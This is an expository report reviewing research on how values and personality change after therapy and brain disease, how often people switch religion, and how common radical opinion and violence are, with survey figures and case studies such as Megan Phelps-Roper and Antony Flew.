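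Bardi and Goodwin name five processes that can start a change in values. Priming, the repeated activation of a value by cues in the surroundings, works only through the automatic route. Direct persuasion by a friend, a preacher or an AI system works only through the effortful one. The other three processes can work through either route: adapting to the demands of a new situation, identifying with an admired group or person, and trying to keep values consistent with other beliefs and behaviour. A religious convert who joins a congregation may experience all five within a few months.

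The model organises existing findings, but few studies have tested it directly. Experiments like those of Maio and colleagues show that a laboratory exercise can shift values, but a shift measured over an afternoon may only mean that the exercise activated certain values temporarily. Pop and David call for more follow-up measurements because researchers don't know how long the new order of values lasts before the old one returns.

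The Bennington women fit the model well. They adapted to a liberal college, and many identified with its teachers and leading students. Under the model, their change may have lasted, when so many others fade, because the husbands and friends they chose afterwards kept activating their new values.

### Deliberate change

People who try to change, with help, change more on average than people who only experience life events. Roberts, Luo and colleagues (2017) combined 207 studies that measured traits during psychotherapy and other programmes in *A Systematic Review of Personality Trait Change Through Intervention*. Over an average of 24 weeks, traits shifted by 0.37 SD. Emotional stability rose most, by 0.57 SD, followed by extraversion, by 0.23 SD.

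The type of therapy made little difference. Patients with anxiety disorders changed most, and those in treatment for substance use changed least.

A rise of 0.57 SD is larger than the whole net fall in neuroticism between ages 15 and 90 that Wright and colleagues found in their combined panels. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of therapy, because people tend to seek treatment when they feel worst, and a depressed person describes herself as more anxious and less sociable than she normally is. Some of the improvement may therefore be a return to how patients were before the episode.

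Two findings suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Roberts, Luo and colleagues also found change in experiments with a control group, whose members would have recovered from a bad patch too. And the changes persisted in studies that retested people after treatment ended. But unless researchers also tested a patient before she fell ill, they cannot tell whether therapy restored her former calm or made her calmer than she had ever been.

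Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues (2021) avoided much of this problem by recruiting people who were not patients. In *Changing Personality Traits with the Help of a Digital Personality Change Intervention*, 1,523 adults each chose a trait to increase or decrease and used a smartphone coaching app for three months, with small daily tasks and chatbot conversations. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to wait a month before starting. Friends, relatives and partners also rated many of the participants.

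| Goal | Change in self-ratings, in SD | Change in observers' ratings, in SD |
|---|---|---|
| To increase a trait | +0.52 | +0.35 |
| To decrease a trait | −0.58 | −0.22 (not significant) |

During the first month, people who had started the programme changed more than those waiting to start it. The changes were still there three months after the programme ended.

The observers' ratings matter because someone who has spent three months trying to become more sociable wants to believe that it worked. Friends and relatives also noticed a change, though a smaller one, when people tried to increase a trait. They were less likely to notice a decrease, perhaps because many participants wanted to be less neurotic, and worry is easier to hide than talkativeness. Observers who knew about the programme may also have looked for improvement.

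The study doesn't show whether the effects last. The waiting group started using the app after a month, so there was no untreated group to compare the later results with. The follow-up also lasted only three months, while the effects of most life events take one to two years to fade. The participants had volunteered to change, so the results don't show how much an app could affect someone who didn't want to change.

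Deliberate programmes can shift values as well. In *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others*, Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014) had students read about the benefits of helping others and then write in favour of it. The students came to value benevolence more, and the effect lasted at least four weeks. The exercise works through effortful thinking, since participants supply their own reasons.

For someone acting on another person's behalf, a change that person sought raises fewer doubts than one that follows an illness. If a client takes a course to become more assertive and then overrules her trustee, she is carrying out a plan she made beforehand.

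### Brain injury, Alzheimer's disease and frontotemporal dementia

Brain damage can change personality far more than events or therapy do. Researchers usually learn about these changes from relatives, because patients are often unaware of them. Relatives rarely filled in a questionnaire about the patient before the illness, so most have to describe the earlier personality from memory, and grief may lead them to overstate the change.

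Norup and Mortensen (2015), in *Prevalence and Predictors of Personality Change After Severe Brain Injury*, asked family members to rate the personalities of 22 patients as they had been before the injury and as they were afterwards. Some injuries came from accidents and others from causes such as strokes. By these ratings, 59% of the patients had changed in personality, most often in neuroticism, extraversion and conscientiousness. With so few patients, the true percentage could be from about 39% to 77%.

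Frost, Farrer and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence of Traumatic Brain Injury in the General Adult Population*, estimate that 12% of adults in developed countries have been knocked out by a head injury (about 17% of men and 9% of women). Most such injuries are mild, so the 59% figure from severe cases cannot be applied to this larger group.

Relatives of people with Alzheimer's disease, the most common cause of dementia, report a consistent pattern of personality change. *Personality Changes in Alzheimer's Disease* (Robins Wahlin and Byrne, 2011) reviewed studies that compared patients' personalities before and after the illness began.

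| Trait | Typical change in Alzheimer's disease, in SD |
|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | −2 to −3 |
| Extraversion | −1 to −2 |
| Neuroticism | +1 to +2 |
| Openness and agreeableness | smaller falls |

A fall of 2 standard deviations in conscientiousness takes someone from the middle of the population to the lowest 2%. This is about 40 times the average significant effect of a life event in the panel studies, and in the opposite direction to normal maturing.

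Some of this decline reflects lost ability. A woman who forgets appointments and leaves bills unpaid will get a low rating for conscientiousness, even if she still cares about being reliable and is distressed to find that she hasn't been. The ratings therefore don't show that her values have changed as much as her behaviour. Families who say that a patient is no longer the same person may be reacting to a change in values or in behaviour.

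It is unclear how early personality begins to change in people who develop dementia. In *Personality Changes During the Preclinical Phase of Alzheimer Disease*, Terracciano, An and colleagues (2017) used repeated self-reports from about 2,000 older Americans, followed for up to 36 years. People who later developed dementia had been more neurotic and less conscientious than the others, but their traits changed no faster than other people's before the diagnosis. Either personality changes mainly once the disease affects daily life, or patients don't notice the first changes in themselves. If patients don't notice, someone who relies on a client's own answers will learn of the change later than the client's family does.

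Frontotemporal dementia affects personality more directly, because it damages the front and sides of the brain, which people need for self-control and for understanding others. In its behavioural form, changes in conduct usually come first, while memory may still be fairly good. The diagnostic criteria that Rascovsky, Hodges and colleagues published in 2011 require at least three of six features:

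- disinhibited behaviour
- apathy
- loss of sympathy or empathy
- repetitive or compulsive behaviour
- changes in eating habits
- poor planning, with memory relatively spared

A considerate, careful man with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia may start to insult strangers, spend money recklessly and show no concern when his wife falls ill. Forgetfulness can't explain the change, since he often remembers what he used to care about but no longer cares about it. Few studies report such changes in standard deviations of the Big Five traits, so it is difficult to compare them numerically with the changes in Alzheimer's disease.

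The disease is rare. In *Prevalence, Characteristics, and Survival of Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration Syndromes* (2016), Coyle-Gilchrist, Dick and colleagues estimate the lifetime risk of this and closely related disorders at about 1 in 742, based on cases in two English counties. It often begins before 65, when relatives and doctors may mistake it for depression, a midlife crisis or a failing marriage.

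Fang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Lifetime Risk and Projected Burden of Dementia*, followed 15,043 adults from four American communities and estimated that 42% of people who reach 55 will develop dementia of any kind by the age of 95. The risk was 48% for women and 35% for men, largely because women live longer. These estimates account for the many people who die of something else first.

Not all of the 42% will change as much as the table shows, since some die soon after diagnosis and others have milder or different forms of the disease. About 4% of people who reach 55 develop dementia by 75, and about 20% by 85, so just over half of all cases begin after 85. A client who is 30 when an assistant or trustee starts working with them is unlikely to develop dementia in the first 40 years, but the risk rises steeply over the next 20.

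## How many people change religion, and what else changes with it

About 35% of American adults no longer have the religious identity they grew up with. Most of them switched before they were 30, many drifted away gradually, and some would name a religion again if an interviewer asked them a year later. So we can't conclude from the 35% figure alone that religion changes far more often than political opinions do.

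### Switching, losing belief and converting

*Religious switching* means having a different religious affiliation from the one a person grew up with, counting "no religion" as an affiliation. Researchers measure it by asking people about their childhood and present religion. People can lose or gain belief without switching. A woman who stops believing in God at 40 may still call herself Catholic for her parents' sake, and researchers who ask only about affiliation will count her as unchanged.

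*Conversion* in the strong sense reorganises a person's life around a new purpose. Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998) note that classic definitions draw on the biblical story of Saul, who persecuted the first Christians until a vision on the road to Damascus made him one of them. In these definitions, conversion radically transforms the self for the better, suddenly or gradually. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, produces the best-known figures on religious change but avoids the word "conversion". Smith, Cooperman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Religious switching* that people move in all directions, including out of religion, and often without any ritual.

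How many people count as switchers depends on how finely researchers divide the religions. Pew's Religious Landscape Study questioned 36,908 American adults in 2023 and 2024, and their answers produce all of the first three figures in the table. The last two are estimates. They multiply the roughly 30% of adults who left a childhood religion by the share of leavers who called a given reason very or extremely important, in a survey of 8,937 adults that Alper, Tevington and colleagues (2025) describe in *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?*

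| Definition | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Changed group, with Baptists, Methodists, atheists, agnostics and so on all separate | 49% |
| Changed group, with all Protestants together and everyone without a religion together | 35% |
| Changed between world religions, or between a religion and none | 28% |
| Left a childhood religion, largely because they stopped believing its teachings | about 14% |
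| Left a childhood religion, largely because they felt called to a new faith | about 5% |

The 5% figure only roughly measures conversion in the strong sense. Some people who feel called to a new faith change little else about their lives. The figure also leaves out people who found a religion after growing up without one, and those who returned to their childhood religion with a new sense of purpose. Even so, the gap between 35% and 5% is wide enough to show that most switching is not conversion like Saul's.

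Leaving a religion doesn't usually mean giving up all religious belief. Among former Protestants who now have no religion, 36% say that not believing in God or a higher power is an important reason for having none, while 49% say it matters little or not at all. Among all those who left a childhood religion, 38% gave gradual drift as an important reason, and 38% said the religion wasn't important in their lives.

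### Rates and directions of switching

Most switching in the United States is out of religion. Smith and colleagues report that 20.2% of adults grew up in a religion and now have none, while only 3.5% did the reverse. Another 10% moved from one religion to another. The Catholic Church has lost 8.4 people through switching for every one it has gained, though immigration has partly made up for the losses.

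People raised in some religions are more likely to stay than people raised in others. About 82% of Americans who grew up Hindu are still Hindu, compared with 70% of those raised Protestant, 57% of those raised Catholic and 45% of those raised Buddhist. Among people raised without a religion, the share who still have none rose from 53% in 2014 to 73% in the latest study, although the overall share of people who switched hardly changed (34% in 2014, 35% now).

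Rates of switching vary much more between countries. Lesage, Starr and Miner (2025), in *Around the World, Many People Are Leaving Their Childhood Religions*, compare surveys of nearly 80,000 people in 36 countries, counting only moves between world religions or between a religion and none. Half of adults in South Korea have switched, as have 36% in the Netherlands, 28% in the United States and 21% in Brazil. In India, Israel, Nigeria and Thailand, the figure is 5% or less. Pew Research Center separately estimates that 10% of adults under 55 worldwide who grew up in a religion have since left it.

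A country's rate of religious switching is a poor measure of how much people's outlooks change. The tenfold difference between South Korea and India or Thailand more likely reflects how hard it is to switch and how much switching involves than how changeable people's personalities are. A person may lose her faith but still identify with her religion when it is bound up with family, marriage and nationality, whereas someone without those ties can stop identifying with a religion without much else changing.

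Switching also goes in both directions. In South Korea, 9% of adults grew up without a religion and now have one, the highest share in the 36 countries. In Singapore, about three people have joined Christianity for each one who has left, whereas in Germany nearly 20 have left for each one who has joined.

### How many people switch after 30

Alper and colleagues asked people who had changed religion how old they were when they did so. Their *American Trends Panel Wave 170* topline (2025) gives answers from 2,476 people.

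| Age at the switch | Share of switchers |
|---|---|
| 12 or younger | 17% |
| 13 to 17 | 29% |
| 18 to 29 | 39% |
| 30 to 49 | 11% |
| 50 or older | 3% |

Only 14% of switchers changed religion at 30 or later. If 35% of adults have switched, these late switchers make up about 5% of all adults. About a fifth of American adults are under 30, so excluding them, roughly 6% of those 30 or older have switched since turning 30.

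Many of those people still have decades in which to switch. Adjusting for the years they haven't yet lived gives a rate of about 3% per decade between 30 and 50, and about half that after 50. At those rates, around one in ten people would switch between 30 and 80. This estimate assumes that people correctly remember how old they were when they switched and that future decades resemble past ones.

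The wording of the question probably makes the estimate too low. People raised in a religion gave the age they stopped identifying with it, not the age they joined another. A man who left the Catholic Church at 17 and became a Buddhist at 45 counts as switching at 17. A woman who left at 20 and returned at 50 doesn't count as a switcher, because her childhood and present religions are the same.

The question's wording matters most for people who join a religion, since they tend to change later than people who leave religion altogether. Of those who left, 53% did so before 18 and another 36% before 30. About three in ten of those who switched religions, or joined one after having none, did so before 18.

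A second method gives a similar figure for leaving Christianity. Pew Research Center's *Modeling the Future of Religion in America* (2022) tracks Americans by decade of birth. Among those born in the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s who grew up Christian, the share still calling themselves Christian fell by an average of about 7 percentage points between around age 30 and 2018. This is a net loss, because anyone who left and came back counts as having stayed. Pew puts recent losses between the ages of 15 and 29 at 31%.

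Whether people leave Christianity later in life seems to depend on the period as well as on their age. In the United States, several generations began leaving later in life only in the 1990s, when leaving was also becoming more common among the young. In Britain, no generation born since the 1930s has lost Christians after 30, although far more Britons had left by that age. But in Australia, the share of people born in the 1950s and early 1960s who were still Christian fell from 61% to 46%, well after they had turned 30. So between 30 and old age, a generation may lose almost none of its remaining Christians or a quarter of them.

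Age comparisons across the 36 countries also suggest that switching happens early. If people kept switching at a steady rate throughout life, older adults would be much more likely than younger ones to have switched. In most countries, roughly equal shares of adults under 35 and over 50 have switched (29% of both groups in Singapore). In 13 countries the share is higher among the younger group, as in Colombia, where 34% of adults under 35 have switched and 14% of those over 50. But this comparison mixes age with generation. Older Colombians grew up when leaving the Church was less acceptable, so their low rate is weak evidence of how late today's young Colombians might switch.

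### People who move in and out

Each of these surveys recorded people's religion only once, so the results can't separate lasting switches from passing answers. In *Secular and Liminal*, Lim, MacGregor and Putnam (2010) used the Faith Matters panel study, which interviewed 3,108 American adults in 2006 and about 62% of them again a year later. Of those who first gave their religion as "nothing in particular", more than 30% named a religion in the second interview. A similar number of people switched in the opposite direction, so the total with no religion stayed almost the same. Catholics (92%) and Protestants (86%) were much more consistent.

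Of the people interviewed twice, 9.6% said "nothing in particular" both times, and 9.4% said it only once. Lim and colleagues call people who said it only once "liminal", meaning half in and half out of a religion.

Several findings suggest that few liminal people had really changed. Among those who had gone from no religion to having one, only 15% reported any change in their beliefs or practices over the previous year, and 8% said they had become more religious. Among those who had gone the other way, just 2% said they had become less religious. Only 4% of the whole liminal group scored higher in the year when they named a religion on all three main measures of religiousness: attendance at services, the importance of religion to their daily lives, and its importance to their sense of who they were.

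The length of time between interviews also made little difference. In the General Social Survey, where interviews were two years apart, 10.4% of people were inconsistent, compared with 9.7% in the American National Election Study, where they were two to four years apart. If real change caused the inconsistency, longer gaps should have produced more of it. Kiley and Vaisey found the same pattern for many opinions, with people's answers varying around a settled position.

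Lim and colleagues estimate that true switchers make up much less than 10% of the liminal group, or less than 1% of all adults in a year. Liminal people were slightly older than those who consistently had no religion, so the in-between state is not a phase of youth. More than 80% of liminal people had some belief in God, and about 40% went to services at least several times a year. A later analysis, with three interviews per person, classed about 20% of Americans as liminal, 10% as consistently non-religious and 70% as consistently religious.

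In any one survey, about half of the 9.4% will say they have no religion. Most of that half presumably grew up with one, so the survey will count them as having left it. It will count the other half as having stayed, although they are no more religious than the first. These errors partly cancel out in the totals but not for individuals. If a user described himself as Methodist one year and as "nothing, really" the next, an assistant would usually be wrong to conclude that he had lost his faith.

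Plain mistakes add to the problem. When Pew read people's earlier answers back to them in 2025, 5% said the record of their current religion was wrong, and 5% said the same of their childhood religion. Alper and colleagues left these people out when they analysed ages and reasons, but most surveys don't include this check.

### What changes along with religion

Paloutzian, Richardson and Rambo (1999) reviewed the research in *Religious Conversion and Personality Change* and concluded that conversion seems to have minimal effect on basic traits such as the Big Five. It can profoundly change a person's goals, feelings, attitudes, behaviour, identity and sense of what life means. Converts often describe a complete transformation, but on this account a sociable, disorganised man who becomes a devout Muslim will probably remain sociable and disorganised, with new goals and a new sense of what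 his life means.

Much of the older evidence came from converts' recollections, and a new outlook can change how people remember their old one. Alper and colleagues raise the same problem about memories of childhood. Among Americans who grew up in a religion, 69% of those who remember the experience as mostly negative now have no religion, compared with 10% of those who remember it as mostly positive. Bad experiences may lead people to leave, but people who have left may also come to remember their childhood religion less kindly.

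Researchers can avoid this problem by testing people before anyone knows who will convert. Harry Hui of the University of Hong Kong and his colleagues did so in *In search of the psychological antecedents and consequences of Christian conversion*. They followed Chinese participants from 2009 to 2012. Of the 455 who were not Christians at the start, 46 became Christian. Believing that there is only one true religion predicted who would convert, but personality, values and psychological symptoms at the start did not.

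According to PsyPost (2018), the converts' anxiety and stress fell over the three years, and they came to value helpfulness, honesty and forgiveness more. The researchers used a matched sample of 92 people, which suggests that they paired each convert with a similar person who had not converted. With 46 people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 SD, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. This study could therefore easily have missed trait changes of the size that most life events produce.

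A larger study followed 181 people who joined a religion and 450 who left one. As conversion approached, the converts prayed more and went to services more often, but their belief in God did not increase. Around the time they converted, they became slightly less emotionally stable, extraverted and agreeable, which the researchers had not expected. People who left a religion became slightly less agreeable, conscientious and open around the time they left, and their beliefs and practices declined before, during and after leaving. Neither group's well-being changed.

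The two studies disagree about whether converts become calmer. *Religion and the Development of Character* (Stronge, Bulbulia and colleagues, 2020), a New Zealand study that also examined personality before and after people gained or lost a religion, seems to fit the larger one. A commentary on Patheos, a website about religion, suggests that the neuroticism it found among converts may arise because joining a religion in a largely secular country leaves people isolated and unsure who they are, but the New Zealand study did not test this explanation. The two studies' disagreement could also come from their measures, since anxiety over recent weeks differs from neuroticism as a lasting trait.

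The studies do agree that the changes in traits are small. They provide less evidence about purpose and meaning, which Paloutzian and colleagues thought conversion changes most. The changes that matter most to converts are the least well measured, because personality research usually includes the Big Five but seldom includes questions about what people live for.

People who leave a religion may keep some of its values. Van Tongeren, DeWall and colleagues (2021) compared religious, formerly religious and never religious adults in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong, and found that the formerly religious still differed from the never religious, which they called "religious residue". But a comparison between groups can't show that each person kept the values they once had. Those who leave may have been less religious from the beginning than those who stay.

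Some people leave a religion because their view of it has changed while their values have stayed the same. Among Americans who left their childhood religion, 34% cited its teachings on social and political issues as an important reason, 32% cited scandals involving its leaders, and 26% cited its treatment of women. A woman who learned from her church that everyone deserves equal respect may keep that value and leave when she decides that the church doesn't live up to it. Among former Protestants who now have no religion, 81% say an important reason is that they can be moral without one, which at least implies that they still think morality matters.

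Anyone acting for such a person would need to ask specific questions, such as whether she still wants to leave money to the church, have a religious funeral or refuse a medical treatment that the religion forbids. They would be wrong to assume that her priorities in general have changed.

### Megan Phelps-Roper and Antony Flew

Megan Phelps-Roper grew up in Westboro Baptist Church in Topeka, Kansas, which her grandfather founded and which consists largely of her relatives. The church is known for picketing funerals with signs saying God hates gay people. She joined the pickets at five and later ran the church's Twitter account. In her memoir *Unfollow* (2019), she describes how strangers on Twitter argued with her so patiently that she began to listen. One of them, the Jewish blogger David Abitbol, asked how a church that followed Jesus could call for the death penalty for gay people, when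 Jesus had said that only someone without sin should cast the first stone.

She had no answer and stopped holding that sign, but she stayed in the church. Her doubts grew when a group of male elders took control and treated members, including her mother, in ways she thought cruel and unscriptural. She left in November 2012, aged 26, with her younger sister Grace. The church forbids contact with former members, so she lost most of her family.

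Afterwards she gave up the church's doctrines and its hostility to gay people and Jews, and she now speaks publicly against the kind of certainty she grew up with. That amounts to a conversion in the strong sense, though out of religion. Much also stayed the same: she still argues in public about right and wrong, still loves the relatives who cut her off, and left partly because she took consistency seriously, as the church had taught her to. A Pew survey would count her as a Protestant who became unaffiliated between 18 and 29, the same category as someone who stopped going to church at college and hardly noticed.

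In 2004, at 81, the philosopher Antony Flew announced that he now accepted some form of intelligence behind the universe, mainly because he could not see how the complexity of DNA had arisen without one. Flew, the son of a Methodist minister, had stopped believing in God at about 15 and become one of the best-known defenders of atheism in the English-speaking world. His new position was deism, belief in a creator who does not intervene in human affairs. He compared his God to Aristotle's and still rejected revelation and life after death. He said he was applying his old rule that one should follow the argument wherever it leads.

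The 2007 book *There Is a God* listed Flew and the Christian writer Roy Abraham Varghese as its authors. Mark Oppenheimer visited Flew for *The New York Times Magazine* and reported that Varghese had done the writing, and that Flew, then 84, had trouble remembering some of the people and arguments in the book. Flew replied through his publisher that he had needed someone to write it because of his age, but that it represented his opinions exactly. He had dementia by the time he died in 2010.

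The doubts about the book apply less to Flew's change of belief. He had announced his deism in 2004, three years before the book, and kept to it in later interviews, so it was not a single confused remark. Some critics suspected that age and friendly Christian correspondents had influenced him even then, and this can't be ruled out. Pew's questions would have missed the change. Flew grew up Protestant and had no religion from his teens onwards, so he would have counted as someone who switched at 15, both before and after he came to believe in a God. A trustee managing his affairs in 2007 would have had good reason to accept the deism as Flew's own view, but much less reason to attribute every argument in the book to him.

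## How many people radicalize, and how many turn back

Radicalization means coming to support or use violence for a political or religious cause. As with religious change, estimates of how common it is depend on what researchers count. About a third of American adults say violence is justified for at least one political aim, but only around 1% approve of murdering a political opponent, and far fewer ever carry out a political attack.

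### Opinion and action

In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) place people on two separate scales, one for opinion and one for action. They picture each scale as a pyramid because the higher levels contain fewer people.

| Level | Opinion | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Top | feels a personal duty to use violence | breaks the law to attack civilians |
| Third | thinks violence for the cause is justified | breaks the law for the cause |
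| Second | believes in the cause but doesn't justify violence | campaigns legally |
| Base | doesn't care about the cause | does nothing |

People can skip levels in either direction, and a high place on one pyramid doesn't imply a high place on the other. In polls, at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain said that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified. That is about 50,000 adults in each country, but McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that perhaps hundreds of people had taken part in jihadist action. Five hundred would be 1% of those who justified the violence, and McCauley and Moskalenko conclude that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them.

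That percentage is a rough estimate, because neither number covers a stated period and some people who acted never held the ideas. Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues also report in *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (2021) that fewer than 1% of radicals turn to violence, but they cite McCauley and Moskalenko for this figure, so it is not independent confirmation.

People often think about extreme acts without carrying them out. McCauley and Moskalenko cite a survey in which about 45% of college students reported suicidal thoughts, while only 5% ever attempt suicide. Many people with violent opinions also lack the means or opportunity to act. Humam al-Balawi, who later blew himself up at a CIA base in Afghanistan, posted jihadist messages online for months but did nothing else until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan.

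Other people become violent without holding radical ideas. They may want revenge or status, or follow a friend or brother who has already joined a violent group. One comparison of 58 homegrown terrorists with 28 non-violent Muslim radicals found that the non-violent radicals were more likely to have joined protests, gone to university and had jobs. Holding radical opinions is therefore not just an early stage of becoming a terrorist.

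### What surveys of violent opinion count

In mid-2025, 35.6% of 8,248 American adults said violence was usually or always justified to advance at least one of 20 political objectives, according to *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025*. Far fewer said they were willing to use violence themselves, even in a situation where they thought it was justified. *Support for authoritarianism and use of force*, based on the same survey, reports that 2.7% were very or completely willing to use violence to oppose the government's enforcement of its policies, and 2.1% to support it.

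Some respondents who say political violence can be justified are thinking of other countries or times. Ohio State University's *Do Americans really support political violence?* describes a study in which an AI interviewer asked people what they meant. Almost 15% said violence could sometimes be justified, but the researcher writes in TribLive that only about 3% had the present-day United States in mind. Others were thinking of the American Revolution or the French Resistance.

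Careless answers inflate the figures further. If 1% of people truly support political violence, and 6% of respondents tick "yes" or "no" at random to finish the survey quickly, half of the random answers will be "yes" and the survey will report almost 4% support. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, found that disengaged respondents and vague questions had inflated earlier estimates. They put support at 6.86% at most, even on generous assumptions.

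Random answers also make people appear to change their minds when they haven't. If the same 6% answer at random again a year later, 1.5% of the sample will seem to have stopped supporting violence and another 1.5% to have started.

Questions about specific acts produce much lower figures. In 73,325 interviews over 15 months, Polarization Research Lab's *Partisan Animosity and America* (2024) found that fewer than 4% of Americans supported crimes such as assault or arson against political opponents. According to Good Authority's *Very few Americans support actual political violence. Many more support intimidation*, about 3% supported partisan murder in the weeks before conservative activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated in September 2025, and 1% in the weeks after.

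Support for violence in general can also shift with the political situation. PRRI's *Political Violence in America* (2026) reports that Republicans became much less likely to agree that violence might be needed after Donald Trump won the 2024 election, while agreement among Democrats rose slightly from a low level. Like shifts in confidence in the executive branch, these changes don't necessarily mean that people's principles changed.

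### From referral to violence

Britain's Prevent programme tries to reach people before they commit or support terrorism. Teachers, police officers and others refer anyone they think may be susceptible to radicalization, so a referral is not evidence of extremist beliefs. STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high* reports 10,293 referrals of 9,957 people in England and Wales in the year to September 2025, or about 16 people per 100,000 residents. Referrals rose 39% from the year before, and officials identified no ideology in 56% of them.

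Panels led by local authorities decide which people need support and adopt their cases. The Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025) reports 8,778 referrals in the year to March 2025. Among the adopted cases with a recorded decision about consent, 767 people consented to support and 616 did not. The panels therefore adopted at least 1,383 cases, about 16% of the number of referrals. At 1,383 cases a year, they would reach about one resident in 900 over 50 years, even if they never adopted the same person twice.

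Even fewer people have acted on radical views. In *The Foreign Fighters Phenomenon in the European Union*, Bibi van Ginkel and Eva Entenmann (2016) estimated that about 4,000 people, or 0.8 per 100,000 residents, had left the EU over several years to join the wars in Syria and Iraq. Rates varied by country. Peter Neumann's 2015 estimates imply about 4 per 100,000 in Belgium but less than 1 per 100,000 in Germany.

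The University of Maryland's PIRUS database (Profiles of Individual Radicalization in the United States) contains more than 3,000 violent and non-violent extremists, with cases going back to 1948. That is about 1 for every 100,000 American adults alive today. The database is a sample drawn from public sources, so the true number is higher, but it would have to be about a thousand times higher to match the 1% who approve of partisan murder.

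| What researchers counted | Count or share | Population | Period | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified violence for at least one of 20 aims | 35.6% | US adults | mid-2025 | 35,600 |
| Willing to use violence against government enforcement | 2.7% | US adults | mid-2025 | 2,700 |
| Supported partisan murder | about 1% | Americans | late 2025 | about 1,000 |
| Referred to Prevent | 9,957 | 62 million in England and Wales | year to September 2025 | 16 |
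| Adopted by a Prevent panel | at least 1,383 cases | 62 million in England and Wales | year to March 2025 | at least 2 |
| Left to fight in Syria or Iraq | about 4,000 | 510 million in the EU | about 2011–2015 | 0.8 |
| Included in PIRUS | over 3,000 | 265 million US adults | since 1948 | over 1 |

The rows cover different countries and periods, so dividing one by another doesn't give the chance of moving between levels. They do show that violent opinion is hundreds or thousands of times more common than violent action.

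### Three years in Zurich

Most of these figures count people at a single point in time, so they can't show who changed. For *Understanding Changes in Violent Extremist Attitudes During the Transition to Early Adulthood* (2021), Nivette, Echelmeyer and colleagues surveyed the same 910 young people in Zurich at 17 and again at 20. Participants rated four statements, including "It's OK to support groups that use violence to fight injustices," from 1 ("fully untrue") to 4 ("fully true").

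Average support fell from 1.80 to 1.58, about a third of a standard deviation. By raw scores, 51% of participants became less supportive, 22% did not change and 27% became more supportive. Using the reliable change index, Nivette and colleagues classed 93.2% as stable, 5.3% as less supportive and 1.4% (13 people) as more supportive.

The index makes these attitudes look more stable than they were. Nivette and colleagues used the correlation between scores at 17 and 20, which was .42, as the questionnaire's reliability. This treats real changes in rank over those three years as measurement error. As a result, a score had to move by 1.41 points to count as a change, on a scale whose lowest and highest scores are only three points apart. Three-quarters of the "stable" group scored 2 or below at 17, so they had no room to fall that far.

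The four statements had an internal consistency of .80. If that is used as the reliability, the threshold for reliable change would be 0.83 points. If the changes also followed a bell curve, roughly 17% to 19% of participants would have fallen by more than that and 5% to 6% would have risen by more than that, compared with the 2.5% expected in each direction from error alone. The correlation between scores three years apart, corrected for unreliability, is about .53, so participants' rank order changed considerably.

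Even so, the 13 people who met the stricter standard changed a great deal, with their average score rising from 1.44, near the bottom of the scale, to 3.15, which indicates clear agreement. At 17 they had looked much like their peers, although the study could miss real differences in so small a group. More participants, 48 in all, moved the other way, and their average score fell from 2.95 to 1.24.

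Support for violence tended to fall when participants' self-control improved, when they handled conflict better, or when their friends disapproved more of violence. Setbacks such as a breakup, a failed school year or contact with the police did not predict changes in support. People who left the study between ages 17 and 20 had been somewhat more supportive of violence, so the results may miss some of those at most risk. The statements also did not specify what the violence was for, so some participants who agreed may have been thinking of resistance to a dictator.

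### Age and the limits of prediction

The Zurich results fit a wider pattern in which support for violence is highest among the young. In a late 2025 survey by PRRI (2026), 59% of Americans aged 18 to 29 completely rejected killing a political opponent to advance their goals, compared with 84% of those over 65. The other 41% of young adults included people who mostly disagreed or had no opinion. Part of the gap may reflect differences between generations rather than age.

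Children aged 11 to 15 made up 36% of Prevent referrals in the year to September 2025. But schools watch children more closely than anyone watches middle-aged adults. According to the Children's Commissioner, nearly three in five referrals of children in 2024–25 came from education, and 79% of all children's cases closed without going further in the programme.

Age also only weakly predicts who will act. In the meta-analysis by Wolfowicz and colleagues, the correlation between age and radical behaviour was only −.10. Nivette and colleagues cite studies in which American right-wing terrorists were older than left-wing ones, and suspects linked to al-Qaeda were older than both. Robert Pape and Keven Ruby found that about two-thirds of the people arrested after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 were 35 or older. They may have adopted their views when they were younger, but their ages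 show that extremist action is not confined to youth.

Wolfowicz and colleagues combined 127 studies to find out what else distinguishes radicals from other people. The table gives some of the correlations with radical behaviour.

| Factor | Correlation with radical behaviour |
|---|---|
| Previous imprisonment | .63 |
| Being male | .39 |
| Recent job loss | .37 |
| Radical attitudes | .30 |
| Low self-control | .28 |
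| Unemployment | .19 |
| Religious conversion | .01 |

Religious converts were slightly more likely than others to hold radical attitudes (.15), but no more likely to act on them. A correlation of .30 means attitudes account for about 9% of the differences in behaviour. The figure for imprisonment comes from only two samples. Most of the studies questioned people only once, so they can't show whether a factor came before radicalization or resulted from it.

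Many of the factors also overlap. In *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested together 12 of the strongest correlates of willingness to use violence, in 10,407 people from 40 countries. Three remained consistently important: finding moral excuses for violence, an obsessive attachment to a cause, and a sense of discrimination against one's group. The first two also mattered among 80 jailed jihadists in Spain, but the evidence that a sense of discrimination mattered was weaker in that group.

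Nobody can pick out future attackers from these factors. Suppose that one adult in 100,000 will carry out an attack, and that a test correctly classifies 95% of attackers and 95% of everyone else, far better than any of these factors could. In a city of a million adults, the test would flag nine or ten attackers and about 50,000 harmless people. Someone who hears a client defend political violence therefore learns very little about whether the client will hurt anyone.

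### Leaving violence and leaving the beliefs

Researchers distinguish *disengagement*, giving up violence, from *deradicalization*, giving up the beliefs that justify it. A militant may stop because he is tired, has children or thinks the campaign has failed, and still believe it was right. McCauley (2020) suggests in *The ABC Model* that programmes may get more people to give up violence if they stop trying to change participants' opinions.

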